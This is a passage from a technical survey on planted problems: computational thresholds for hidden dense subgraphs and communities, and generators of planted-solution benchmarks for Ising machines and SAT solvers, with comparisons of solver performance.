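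Sohn and Wein (2025), in *Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials*, removed the loss of D(D + 1) and found the exact constant. For groups larger than √n that make up a vanishing share of the graph, low-degree estimation fails when λ is below 1/√e ≈ 0.607. Above this value, polynomials with degree of order log n achieve almost exact recovery. The lower bound covers degrees up to a constant times p₀(1 − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀)², which is 400 in the example. This matches the running time of the best known algorithms for the closely related problem of a submatrix with a raised mean, which is roughly exponential in the same quantity.

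The constant 1/√e is also the limit of belief propagation for planted cliques. Kunisky and Mao beat that limit by counting patterns with more edges than a tree. In a clique, the extra edges don't lower a pattern's mean, because every pair of members is connected. In a faint group, each extra edge multiplies the mean by a small factor, 0.05 in the example, so adding edges hurts more than it helps.

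### Correcting the edge count

A planter can hide the surplus edges by slightly lowering the edge probability outside the group. Equivalently, one can compare the planted graph with a null graph of edge probability 0.5000025 instead of 0.5. The edge count then provides no evidence of planting, but the members still have higher degrees than other vertices. In the example, the spread of the degrees shifts by 1.8 standard deviations, about half the original shift in the edge count.

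Schramm and Wein analysed such corrections for the submatrix problem, and Bresler and Jiang extended the test based on the spread of the degrees to graphs. In terms of the exponents a and b, the limits are

| What the null distribution matches | Evidence that remains | Detection works for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | number of edges | a < 2(b − 1/2) |
| Average of every entry | squared degrees | a < 3/2 · (b − 1/2) |
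| Averages and covariances | cubed degrees | a < 4/3 · (b − 1/2) |

Efficient recovery still requires a < b − 1/2, so the gap shrinks but does not close. Each correction removes the evidence from the smallest remaining trees. Trees with ℓ edges give the limit (1 + 1/ℓ)(b − 1/2), which approaches the recovery limit only slowly as ℓ grows. Schramm and Wein did not see how to correct further, since matching higher moments requires a non-Gaussian null distribution.

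The gap closes if the planter also adjusts the edges between the group and the rest so that all vertices have the same expected degree. Any pattern with a vertex of degree 1, including every tree, then averages to zero. Cycles still contribute, but without the factor s²/n. Bresler and Jiang prove that, under a variant of the planted clique conjecture, no efficient algorithm can detect the planting anywhere in the range a > b − 1/2. It follows that no efficient algorithm can certify that null graphs have no group this dense. But these planted graphs differ from the original ones, so the result does not show that the original groups are hard to find.

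### Hardness of recovery from hardness of detection

A recovery algorithm receives only planted graphs, so its success does not depend on the null distribution. If it succeeds, it can be used to test the planted distribution against any null distribution whose graphs lack comparably dense groups. To show that recovery is hard, it is therefore enough to find one such null distribution that is hard to distinguish from the planted one.

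Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*, doubted that the ordinary planted clique conjecture could explain the gap. Detection and recovery are equivalent for cliques, and clique detection translates naturally into dense subgraph detection, which counting edges makes easy. Bresler and Jiang instead translate clique detection into detection with a corrected edge count. They start from a planted clique with some leaked information. The vertices are divided into s known parts, and each part contains exactly one clique member. There is then one planted edge between every pair of parts, and the reduction spreads its effect over many possible edges, slightly raising the probability of each.

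If detecting such cliques is hard below √n, exact recovery of the dense subgraph is hard for a > 3/2 · (b − 1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. This was the first evidence for the gap to come from a planted clique reduction. The reduction doesn't cover the range from b − 1/2 to 3/2 · (b − 1/2), where the evidence comes from restricted classes of algorithms, including low-degree polynomials.

Li uses a different argument for this range, which hides one planted instance among M null ones. Splitting the data turns a recovery algorithm into a test that detects a fixed share of planted instances and almost never raises a false alarm. For the submatrix version of the example, the false alarm rate is about e^(−250,000c) for some constant c, so the test can still find the planted instance among an enormous number of null ones. Hiding the planted instance this way divides the squared low-degree advantage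 by about M. If M is much larger than the original squared advantage and much smaller than the inverse of the false alarm rate, low-degree tests fail even though the recovery-based test succeeds.

If low-degree tests correctly predict hardness for this hidden-instance problem, then partial recovery with a > b − 1/2 takes time at least exp(n^(2a − o(1))), about as long as the best known algorithms take. The assumption is significant because the conjecture behind it is false in general, as the hidden polynomial and the hidden rank deficit showed, and because the hidden-instance problem lacks the full symmetry that the conjecture required. Sohn and Wein's bound doesn't need this assumption, but it applies only to polynomials.

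### Two communities

In the stochastic block model, every vertex belongs to a hidden community. Perkins (2024), in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, describes it as a simple model of clustering. In the two-community version, each vertex joins one of the communities at random. Two vertices have an edge with probability c_in/n if they are in the same community and c_out/n otherwise. All vertices have the same expected degree d = (c_in + c_out)/2, so neither the edge count nor the degrees reveal the communities.

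In 2011 Decelle, Krzakala, Moore and Zdeborová used the cavity method to predict a sharp threshold at

(c_in − c_out)² = 2(c_in + c_out).

Belief propagation should find a partition correlated with the planted one above the threshold, and no algorithm should do so below it. Mossel, Neeman and Sly proved that below the threshold, partial recovery is impossible and the block model is contiguous with a plain random graph of the same average degree, which makes strong detection impossible too. Massoulié, and independently Mossel, Neeman and Sly, then gave efficient algorithms for partial recovery above the threshold. Strong detection and partial recovery therefore become possible at the same threshold, and both can be done efficiently above it.

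If each vertex has on average ten neighbours, six in its own community and four in the other, the model is below the threshold. Cycle counts of all lengths together shift by only 0.12 standard deviations, and even the best test errs on nearly 48 per cent of large graphs. With seven neighbours in its own community and three in the other, the model is above the threshold. Long cycles then make detection reliable, and an efficient algorithm can find a partition that is better than guessing.

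### More communities

With q communities of equal expected size, let θ = (c_in − c_out)/(qd). Efficient algorithms achieve partial recovery when dθ² > 1, the Kesten–Stigum threshold. For two communities, this is the threshold given above. Planted colouring is the case c_in = 0, where the condition becomes d > (q − 1)².

With enough communities, exhaustive search succeeds at lower degrees. Banks, Moore, Neeman and Netrapalli proved this in 2016 by looking for any partition with the expected numbers of edges within and between communities. There are about qⁿ partitions to rule out. For each edge, a partition unrelated to the planted one has to match the planted share of edges within communities by chance, and the probability that one does shrinks exponentially with the number of edges. Once

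d > 2q ln q / [(1 + (q − 1)θ) ln(1 + (q − 1)θ) + (q − 1)(1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)],

every partition that fits as well as the planted one is correlated with it. In some cases this bound lies below the Kesten–Stigum threshold. When vertices favour their own community, this happens from 11 communities on, and when they avoid it, from five.

With 50 communities and θ = 0.1, about 12 per cent of edges join vertices of the same community, compared with 2 per cent for a random partition.

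| Average degree | Detection and partial recovery |
|---|---|
| Below 15.9 | strong detection and partial recovery impossible |
| 15.9 to 67 | not settled by these bounds |
| 67 to 100 | possible by exhaustive search, no efficient method known |
| Above 100 | efficient |

Unlike in the dense subgraph problem, no simple statistic detects the communities in the band from 67 to 100. Detection and recovery are possible there, but both seem to take exponential time.

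Hopkins and Steurer showed in 2017 that low-degree tests fail to detect communities below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, and asked whether the same holds for recovery. Sohn and Wein showed in 2025 that it does for up to about n^(1/8) communities. Below the threshold, polynomials whose degree is a small power of n predict whether two given vertices are in the same community essentially no better than a constant guess. The most informative patterns are paths between the two vertices. Later work that Li cites extends the result to almost √n communities.

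*Low degree conjecture implies sharp computational thresholds in stochastic block model* (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion under a stronger assumption, namely that low-degree polynomials achieve the best possible testing advantage for their running time. Sohn and Wein describe the result as ruling out partial recovery by any algorithm that runs in time exp(n^0.99). Li points out that the submatrix problem violates the assumption, because slow recovery algorithms there yield tests with a far larger advantage. The 2025 paper leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could improve a very faint initial guess, with a correlation of n^(−0.49), to partial recovery below the threshold.

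When there are more than √n communities, each has fewer than √n vertices, and the Kesten–Stigum threshold no longer marks the limit of efficient algorithms. The same change occurs for a single dense group of n^ξ vertices in a sparse graph when ξ < 1/2. Let p₁ be the edge probability inside the group and p₀ the edge probability elsewhere. An algorithm by Bhaskara and colleagues counts caterpillars, which are paths with additional leaves, and succeeds when p₁ exceeds p₀^ξ by a power of n. Schramm and Wein suspected in 2020 that a better algorithm would work down to about √p₀. *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA* (2026) proves that low-degree estimation fails below p₀^ξ. With a million vertices, a group of 250 and p₀ = 0.001, p₀^ξ is about 0.063 and √p₀ is about 0.032, ignoring constants.

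## Benchmark generators with planted solutions

Anyone who tests a solver on planted instances already knows that they are planted, so detection matters less here than recovery. A good benchmark should not let the solver reach the hidden solution by a shortcut that other problems lack. Much of the work on such generators concerns Ising machines, devices built to minimise a cost of the form

E(s) = −(sum over pairs of J_ij · s_i · s_j),

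where each spin s_i is +1 or −1. A positive coupling J_ij rewards equal spins, and a negative one rewards opposite spins. Planting supplies the true minimum, which usually takes too long to find in a large problem with random couplings.

### Building the cost and disguising the state

The generator writes the cost as a sum of small terms and chooses each term so that the hidden state t minimises it. No state can then beat t on any term, so

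E(s) = E₁(s) + E₂(s) + … ≥ E₁(t) + E₂(t) + … = E(t).

Other states may tie with t, but none has a lower cost.

Designers usually start with the state in which every spin is +1, because terms that it minimizes are easy to write down. They then pick a random sign t_i for every spin and replace J_ij by J_ij · t_i · t_j. This moves the minimum from the all-plus state to t and leaves every energy level unchanged.

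In the product of the couplings around any closed loop, each t_i appears twice and cancels. Flipping variables therefore hides where the solution is, but not a generator's bias toward certain kinds of loop.

A loop is frustrated if the product of its couplings is negative. Take a loop of L couplings, all +1 except for one reversed to −1. Satisfying all of them would require the spins to change sign exactly once on the way round, which is impossible because they must return to their starting value. At least one coupling is therefore violated and adds +1, while each of the others adds −1 at best. The minimum energy is

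−(L − 1) + 1 = −(L − 2),

or −6 for a loop of eight. The all-plus state reaches this value by violating the reversed coupling. Seven other states, not counting mirror images, reach it by violating one of the other couplings. A single loop says little about the hidden state, and the problem becomes interesting only where loops overlap.

### Frustrated loops

In *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions*, Hen, Job and colleagues (2015) built problems with planted solutions for the D-Wave Two, a quantum annealer. The device starts in a simple quantum state and gradually switches on the problem's energy function, so that it may end in a state of low energy. Their generator runs random walks along the device's couplings until each walk crosses itself, and keeps the resulting loop if it has at least eight couplings. It sets each loop's couplings to favor the hidden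 state, reverses one at random, and adds all the loops together.

The difficulty depends on the number of loops per spin and is greatest at about 0.17. With fewer loops, most do not overlap and a solver can treat them separately. With many more, the loops that share a coupling mostly contribute the same sign to it, and the frustration cancels.

This addition also leaves clues to the hidden state. If two loops of eight share a coupling, both leave it satisfied with probability 49/64 and both reverse it with probability 1/64. In the remaining cases the two contributions cancel. A shared coupling of strength 2 therefore agrees with the hidden state 98 per cent of the time, against 87.5 per cent for a coupling in a single loop. In *From Near to Eternity*, Hamze, Jacob and colleagues (2017) describe these strengthened couplings as hints to the solver and say they make the problems relatively easy.

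Hen and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to recover the separate loops from their sum. But a solver can work without them by satisfying the strong couplings first.

### Tiles that share no couplings

Hamze and colleagues avoid the hints by never summing couplings. They select unit cubes of a three-dimensional lattice that share corners but no edges, so every coupling belongs to exactly one cube and every spin to two. All couplings are +1 or −1, and the all-plus state is one of each cube's minima.

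Solving the problem is like solving a tiling puzzle, where one picks a minimum for each cube so that neighbouring cubes have the same values at their shared corners. The puzzle is easier when the cubes have few minima, since there are few choices to try, and would also be easier if they had very many, since almost any choice would fit. The generator controls difficulty by varying the mix of cube types, which have one, two, four or eight minima, not counting mirror images.

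The hardest mixtures tested consisted mainly of cubes with eight minima, in which all six faces are frustrated. On lattices of 8 × 8 × 8 spins, one measure of energy-landscape roughness was 100 to 1,000 times higher for these mixtures than for random couplings. Two other algorithms ranked the mixtures in nearly the same order. The average number of minima per cube predicted difficulty better than the number of frustrated faces did.

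These problems are hard but not quiet. A cube with random ±1 couplings has six frustrated faces with probability 1/32. The lattice contains 128 selected cubes, so a null instance would match the hardest planted type with probability (1/32)^128, or about 10^(−193). Multiplying the couplings around each face detects the planting immediately, even after the disguise. This narrows each cube to 16 of its 256 states but does not reveal the hidden state.

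The same idea works on a square lattice, with squares in place of cubes. In *Computational hardness of spin-glass problems with tile-planted solutions*, Perera, Hamze and colleagues (2019) arrange the planted squares like the dark squares of a chessboard and give each of them one negative coupling. All planted squares and 15/32 of the others are then frustrated, so about 73 per cent of all squares are frustrated instead of 50.

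The instances use four types of square, with one to four minima. In mixtures of the types with one and three minima, difficulty peaks when about 35 per cent of the squares have a single minimum. Near that point the spins begin to align across the whole lattice, which slows local search. Exact algorithms for planar graphs solve all these instances in polynomial time, so the instances are hard only for solvers that ignore the planar layout.

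### Planting with linear equations

**Wishart planting** couples every pair of spins. Hamze, Raymond and colleagues (2019), in *Wishart planted ensemble*, draw M lists of n random coefficients and adjust each list w so that the products w_i · t_i sum to zero. The cost is half the sum over all lists of

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_n·s_n)²,

which is zero at s = t. Expanding the squares gives an ordinary cost with pairwise couplings.

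The ratio M/n controls the difficulty. With very few equations and coefficients of limited precision, many states satisfy all the equations closely enough, while the hidden state becomes easy to find when there are many equations. Problems in between can be very hard even at small sizes. Parallel tempering, which runs copies of the search at different temperatures and swaps them, could not find even an approximate solution at 64 spins in about 11 hours.

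An eigenvalue calculation shows that the easy range begins at M = n. Before the generator removes the diagonal, the coupling matrix has eigenvalue 0 in the direction of the hidden state t and no positive eigenvalues. For M > n, all other eigenvalues of a large matrix lie below about −(√(M/n) − 1)², which is −1 when M = 4n, so the top eigenvector gives t. Removing the diagonal changes little, because its entries are nearly equal. For M < n, many other directions also have eigenvalue 0, so the top eigenvector no longer identifies t. Hamze and colleagues find the same boundary by a different method. Below M = n, the state with no information about t remains stable at every temperature above zero, so local search has nothing to guide it toward t.

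**Equation planting** uses XOR equations. In spin form, an equation fixes the product of three spins, but most Ising machines accept only pairs. Hen (2019), in *Equation Planting*, therefore adds an auxiliary spin a to every equation. For s₁s₂s₃ = 1, the pairwise cost is

(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₁) + 2a(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) − 2a.

With the best choice of a, this equals −4 if the equation holds and −2 if it doesn't.

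Hen's test case is 3-regular 3-XORSAT, in which each equation has three variables and each variable appears in three equations. The median time for parallel tempering grew like e^(0.13n), or by a factor of 3.7 for every ten variables added. States with almost minimal energy typically differed from the solution on about 60 per cent of the spins, so a low energy did not indicate where the solution was.

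This planting is exactly quiet when the left-hand sides of the equations are linearly independent. Because there are as many equations as variables, every choice of right-hand sides then gives exactly one solution. Z is always 1, and planting a random solution produces the same distribution as drawing the right-hand sides at random. For equations on random triples, Ricci-Tersenghi, Weigt and Zecchina found in *Simplest random K-satisfiability problem* that a planted solution leaves the statistical properties of large instances unchanged up to 0.918 equations per variable.

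Gaussian elimination solves these systems anyway. The translation into pairs hides the equations only superficially. An auxiliary spin has three neighbours while an ordinary spin usually has nine, and anyone who notices this can read off the equations. Hen suggests varying the translation, weighting the terms at random, mixing equation lengths or adding other terms that the hidden state also minimises. It was an open question whether any such disguise is provably hard to undo.

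**Added nonlinearity** stops elimination from solving the whole system, as in the regular XOR formulas that Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová counted among the hardest satisfiable 3-SAT benchmarks. If 20 of 1,000 independent equations are nonlinear, elimination on the other 980 leaves 2²⁰ (about a million) assignments to try. For the difficulty to grow exponentially with n, the number of nonlinear equations must grow in proportion to n. Because the XOR formulas are regular, counting occurrences reveals nothing about the planted solution.

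### Forced Model RB

Model RB makes planting quiet by giving each variable many possible values. There are n variables with n^a values each, and c · n ln n constraints. A constraint picks k variables and allows a random share 1 − p of the combinations of their values. The average number of solutions is

E[Z] = n^(an) · (1 − p)^(c·n ln n),

and solutions disappear where the exponents balance, at c = −a/ln(1 − p).

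The forced version first picks a hidden solution. For each constraint, it puts that solution's values on the list of allowed combinations, then fills the rest of the list at random. Planting the solution this way affects another assignment only through constraints where the two agree on all k variables. For a random assignment, the expected number of such constraints is c · n^(1−ak) · ln n, which tends to zero if a > 1/k. In k-SAT, by contrast, a random assignment agrees with the hidden one on all the variables of a fixed share of the clauses, 1 in 2^k.

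In *Hiding solutions in model RB*, Zhou (2021) proved that E[Z³]/E[Z]³ tends to 1 below the satisfiability threshold. The variance of Z/E[Z] therefore vanishes, and so does the total variation distance between forced and unforced instances, which is the strongest sense of quietness. Zhou also showed that hiding two solutions leaves the expected number of solutions asymptotically unchanged.

The theorem doesn't cover instances at or above the threshold, where benchmarks are hardest. For that range, *The solution space structure of planted constraint satisfaction problems with growing domains* (Xu and Zhang, 2021) describes the solutions around the hidden one. With k = 2, p = 0.4 and a = 0.8, the group of solutions around the hidden solution separates from the rest at c = 1.0. The solutions outside this group disappear at 1.57, and the hidden solution has no neighbouring solutions left at 2.25.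 Much denser instances become tractable because the landscape has a single valley that leads to the solution.

Xu and Zhang expect the hardest instances when the hidden solution is already isolated at the satisfiability threshold. With k = 2 and p = 0.4, this requires a to exceed about 1.77, which for 100 variables means more than roughly 3,400 values per variable. Instances with far fewer values are also difficult in practice. In 2005 Ke Xu published frb100-40, which has 100 variables with 40 values each, and predicted that nobody would solve it on a PC within 24 hours in the next 20 years. It was still unsolved in 2021.

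### Head-to-head results

In 2015 Hen and colleagues compared the D-Wave Two, using up to 503 qubits, with several classical algorithms on frustrated-loop problems. At the loop densities where the problems were hardest, the annealer's solution time grew faster with problem size than that of the best classical solvers. At 0.4 or more loops per spin, where the problems were easier, it grew more slowly than even the solution time of an algorithm tuned to the device's wiring.

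The apparent advantage is weak evidence because the device could not run for less than 20 microseconds, which is longer than small problems need. This inflates its times on small problems, so its run time seems to grow more slowly with problem size than it does. A measured speedup may therefore be an artifact of the minimum run time, although any slowdown measured despite this bias is real.

Kowalsky, Albash and colleagues compared six solvers on equation-planted problems in *3-Regular 3-XORSAT Planted Solutions Benchmark of Classical and Quantum Heuristic Optimizers* (2021). They measured the time each solver needed to find the solution with 99 per cent probability and fitted it to 10^(xN + y), where N is the total number of bits, including the auxiliary ones.

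| Solver | Hardware | Exponent x | Instances | Bits that make the time ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATonGPU | graphics processor | 0.0171 | median | 58 |
| Fujitsu Digital Annealer | special-purpose chip | 0.0190 | third quartile | 53 |
| Toshiba Simulated Bifurcation Machine | graphics processor | 0.0234 | third quartile | 43 |
| Parallel tempering | one processor core | 0.0248 | median | 40 |
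| Virtual MemComputing Machine | ordinary processor | 0.025 | median | 40 |
| D-Wave Advantage | quantum annealer | 0.08 ± 0.04 | median | 12 |

The quantum annealer scaled worst, even though the researchers searched for a good layout on the device for each instance. One reason is that its wiring cannot represent the instances directly, so it needs several physical spins for one logical spin. Noise probably also contributed.

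SATonGPU was also at least 100 times faster than the others in absolute time. It received the original three-variable equations instead of the pairwise version, and ran 327,680 searches in parallel. Kowalsky and colleagues think this shows the limits of benchmarking on one problem class, whose simple structure allowed a highly specialised algorithm. They do not conclude that special hardware is futile.

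Recent results use several different measures of success:

- **Distance from the optimum.** On 3-regular 3-XORSAT, the developers of *VeloxQ* (2025) report that their solver and parallel annealing found high-quality solutions, while simulated bifurcation ended up almost 15 per cent from the optimum on the largest problems. Kowalsky and colleagues consider this problem class ill suited to comparing approximate solutions.
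- **Time to get close.** *Simulated Bifurcation Quantum Annealing* (2026) links several copies of a simulated bifurcation search. On planted instances, the linked copies came within 0.2 or 0.3 per cent of the minimum faster than the standard method, and their advantage grew with size.
- **Time to the exact solution.** On planted two-dimensional problems, the solver in *Cosm* (2026) took from 6 to 78 milliseconds at the five largest sizes. Its time grew like 10^(0.139 · side length), more slowly than the times of seven earlier solvers.
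- **Size.** *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) uses hardware bits that flip at random with adjustable bias. In single runs on planted problems with 39,040 and 80,800 spins, the energy approached the planted minimum. The problems had the wiring patterns of quantum annealers. One run per pattern gives no information about scaling.

### What a fast time shows

A solver's chance of success within any time limit differs between the planted and null distributions by at most their total variation distance. Below the satisfiability threshold, this distance is small for large forced Model RB instances, so results on them carry over to unforced ones. For tile planting, the distance is close to 1, so a fast solving time is not by itself evidence that the solver would be fast on instances with random couplings.

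Knowledge of the generator may help even a general-purpose solver. In *From spin glasses to hard satisfiable formulas*, Jia, Moore and Selman planted XOR equations on a regular triangular lattice. WalkSAT failed to solve a formula with 256 variables in a billion flips. A related local search accepts a flip only if the number of violated clauses stays within a fixed margin of the best value so far. It solved the formula in all 50 trials, with a median of 1.1 million flips, but only when the margin was five, the exact height of the barriers in this lattice. With a margin of four or six, it never succeeded within ten million flips.

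Hiding the equations from the solver offers only partial protection. *A Generative Neural Annealer for Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization* lets the solver see only how many XOR equations an assignment violates, and describes the problem as challenging in this form. But a program that can choose which assignments to evaluate can reconstruct the equations. It evaluates one assignment and all those that differ from it on up to three variables. Comparing the eight results for any three variables shows whether an equation links them and what its right-hand side is. For 100 variables, this takes 166,751 evaluations, after which elimination solves the equations.

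Slow times can also be misleading. All six solvers in the 2021 comparison took exponential time on problems that elimination solves in polynomial time. Their times are useful for comparing how well heuristics search a landscape without clues to the solution. But even if an annealer had beaten the other five solvers, that would not have shown a quantum speedup for the underlying problem.

One response is to test on several generators, since a solver that exploits the eigenvectors of one problem family gains nothing from them on another. *Chook* (Perera, Akpabio and colleagues, 2020) provides an open-source program that generates tile-planted, Wishart and equation-planted problems, among others.

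### What the instances are meant to resemble

A generator is quiet only relative to a stated reference distribution. Ahmadi and colleagues define detection as deciding whether a formula came from the planted distribution or from a reference distribution, which is usually uniform over clauses. A programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, used their formulas to test quantum-inspired solvers, and Ahmadi and colleagues describe the formulas as among the most challenging instances in that project. Being hard and quiet does not show that the formulas resemble the optimisation problems these solvers are built for.

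Whether a test detects planting can depend on the reference distribution. In a Wishart instance with 1,000 spins and 500 equations, about half the eigenvalues of the coupling matrix are nearly equal. This never happens with independent random couplings, so a simple test can tell the two apart. If the reference distribution instead builds its couplings from 500 random equations with no planted solution, the same cluster of eigenvalues appears and this test fails.

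Industrial problems, such as circuits, timetables and delivery routes, do not come from a known random distribution, so there is no average Z to calculate or likelihood ratio to test.

Matching random 3-SAT does not make a formula look like a circuit. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes three clauses:

(not c or a), (not c or b), (c or not a or not b).

The third clause shares two variables with each of the others. A circuit with 10,000 such gates therefore contains at least 20,000 pairs of clauses that share two variables, compared with about 144 in a random 3-SAT formula with four clauses per variable. A planted formula that perfectly matches the random one differs from the circuit just as much.

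A designer could take random circuits as the null distribution and test whether planting is quiet relative to them. Clause weights that balance literals in random k-SAT might not work there, because short loops of clauses occur at every gate. Even if a generator passed this test, the designer would still have to show that real circuits resemble the random ones.
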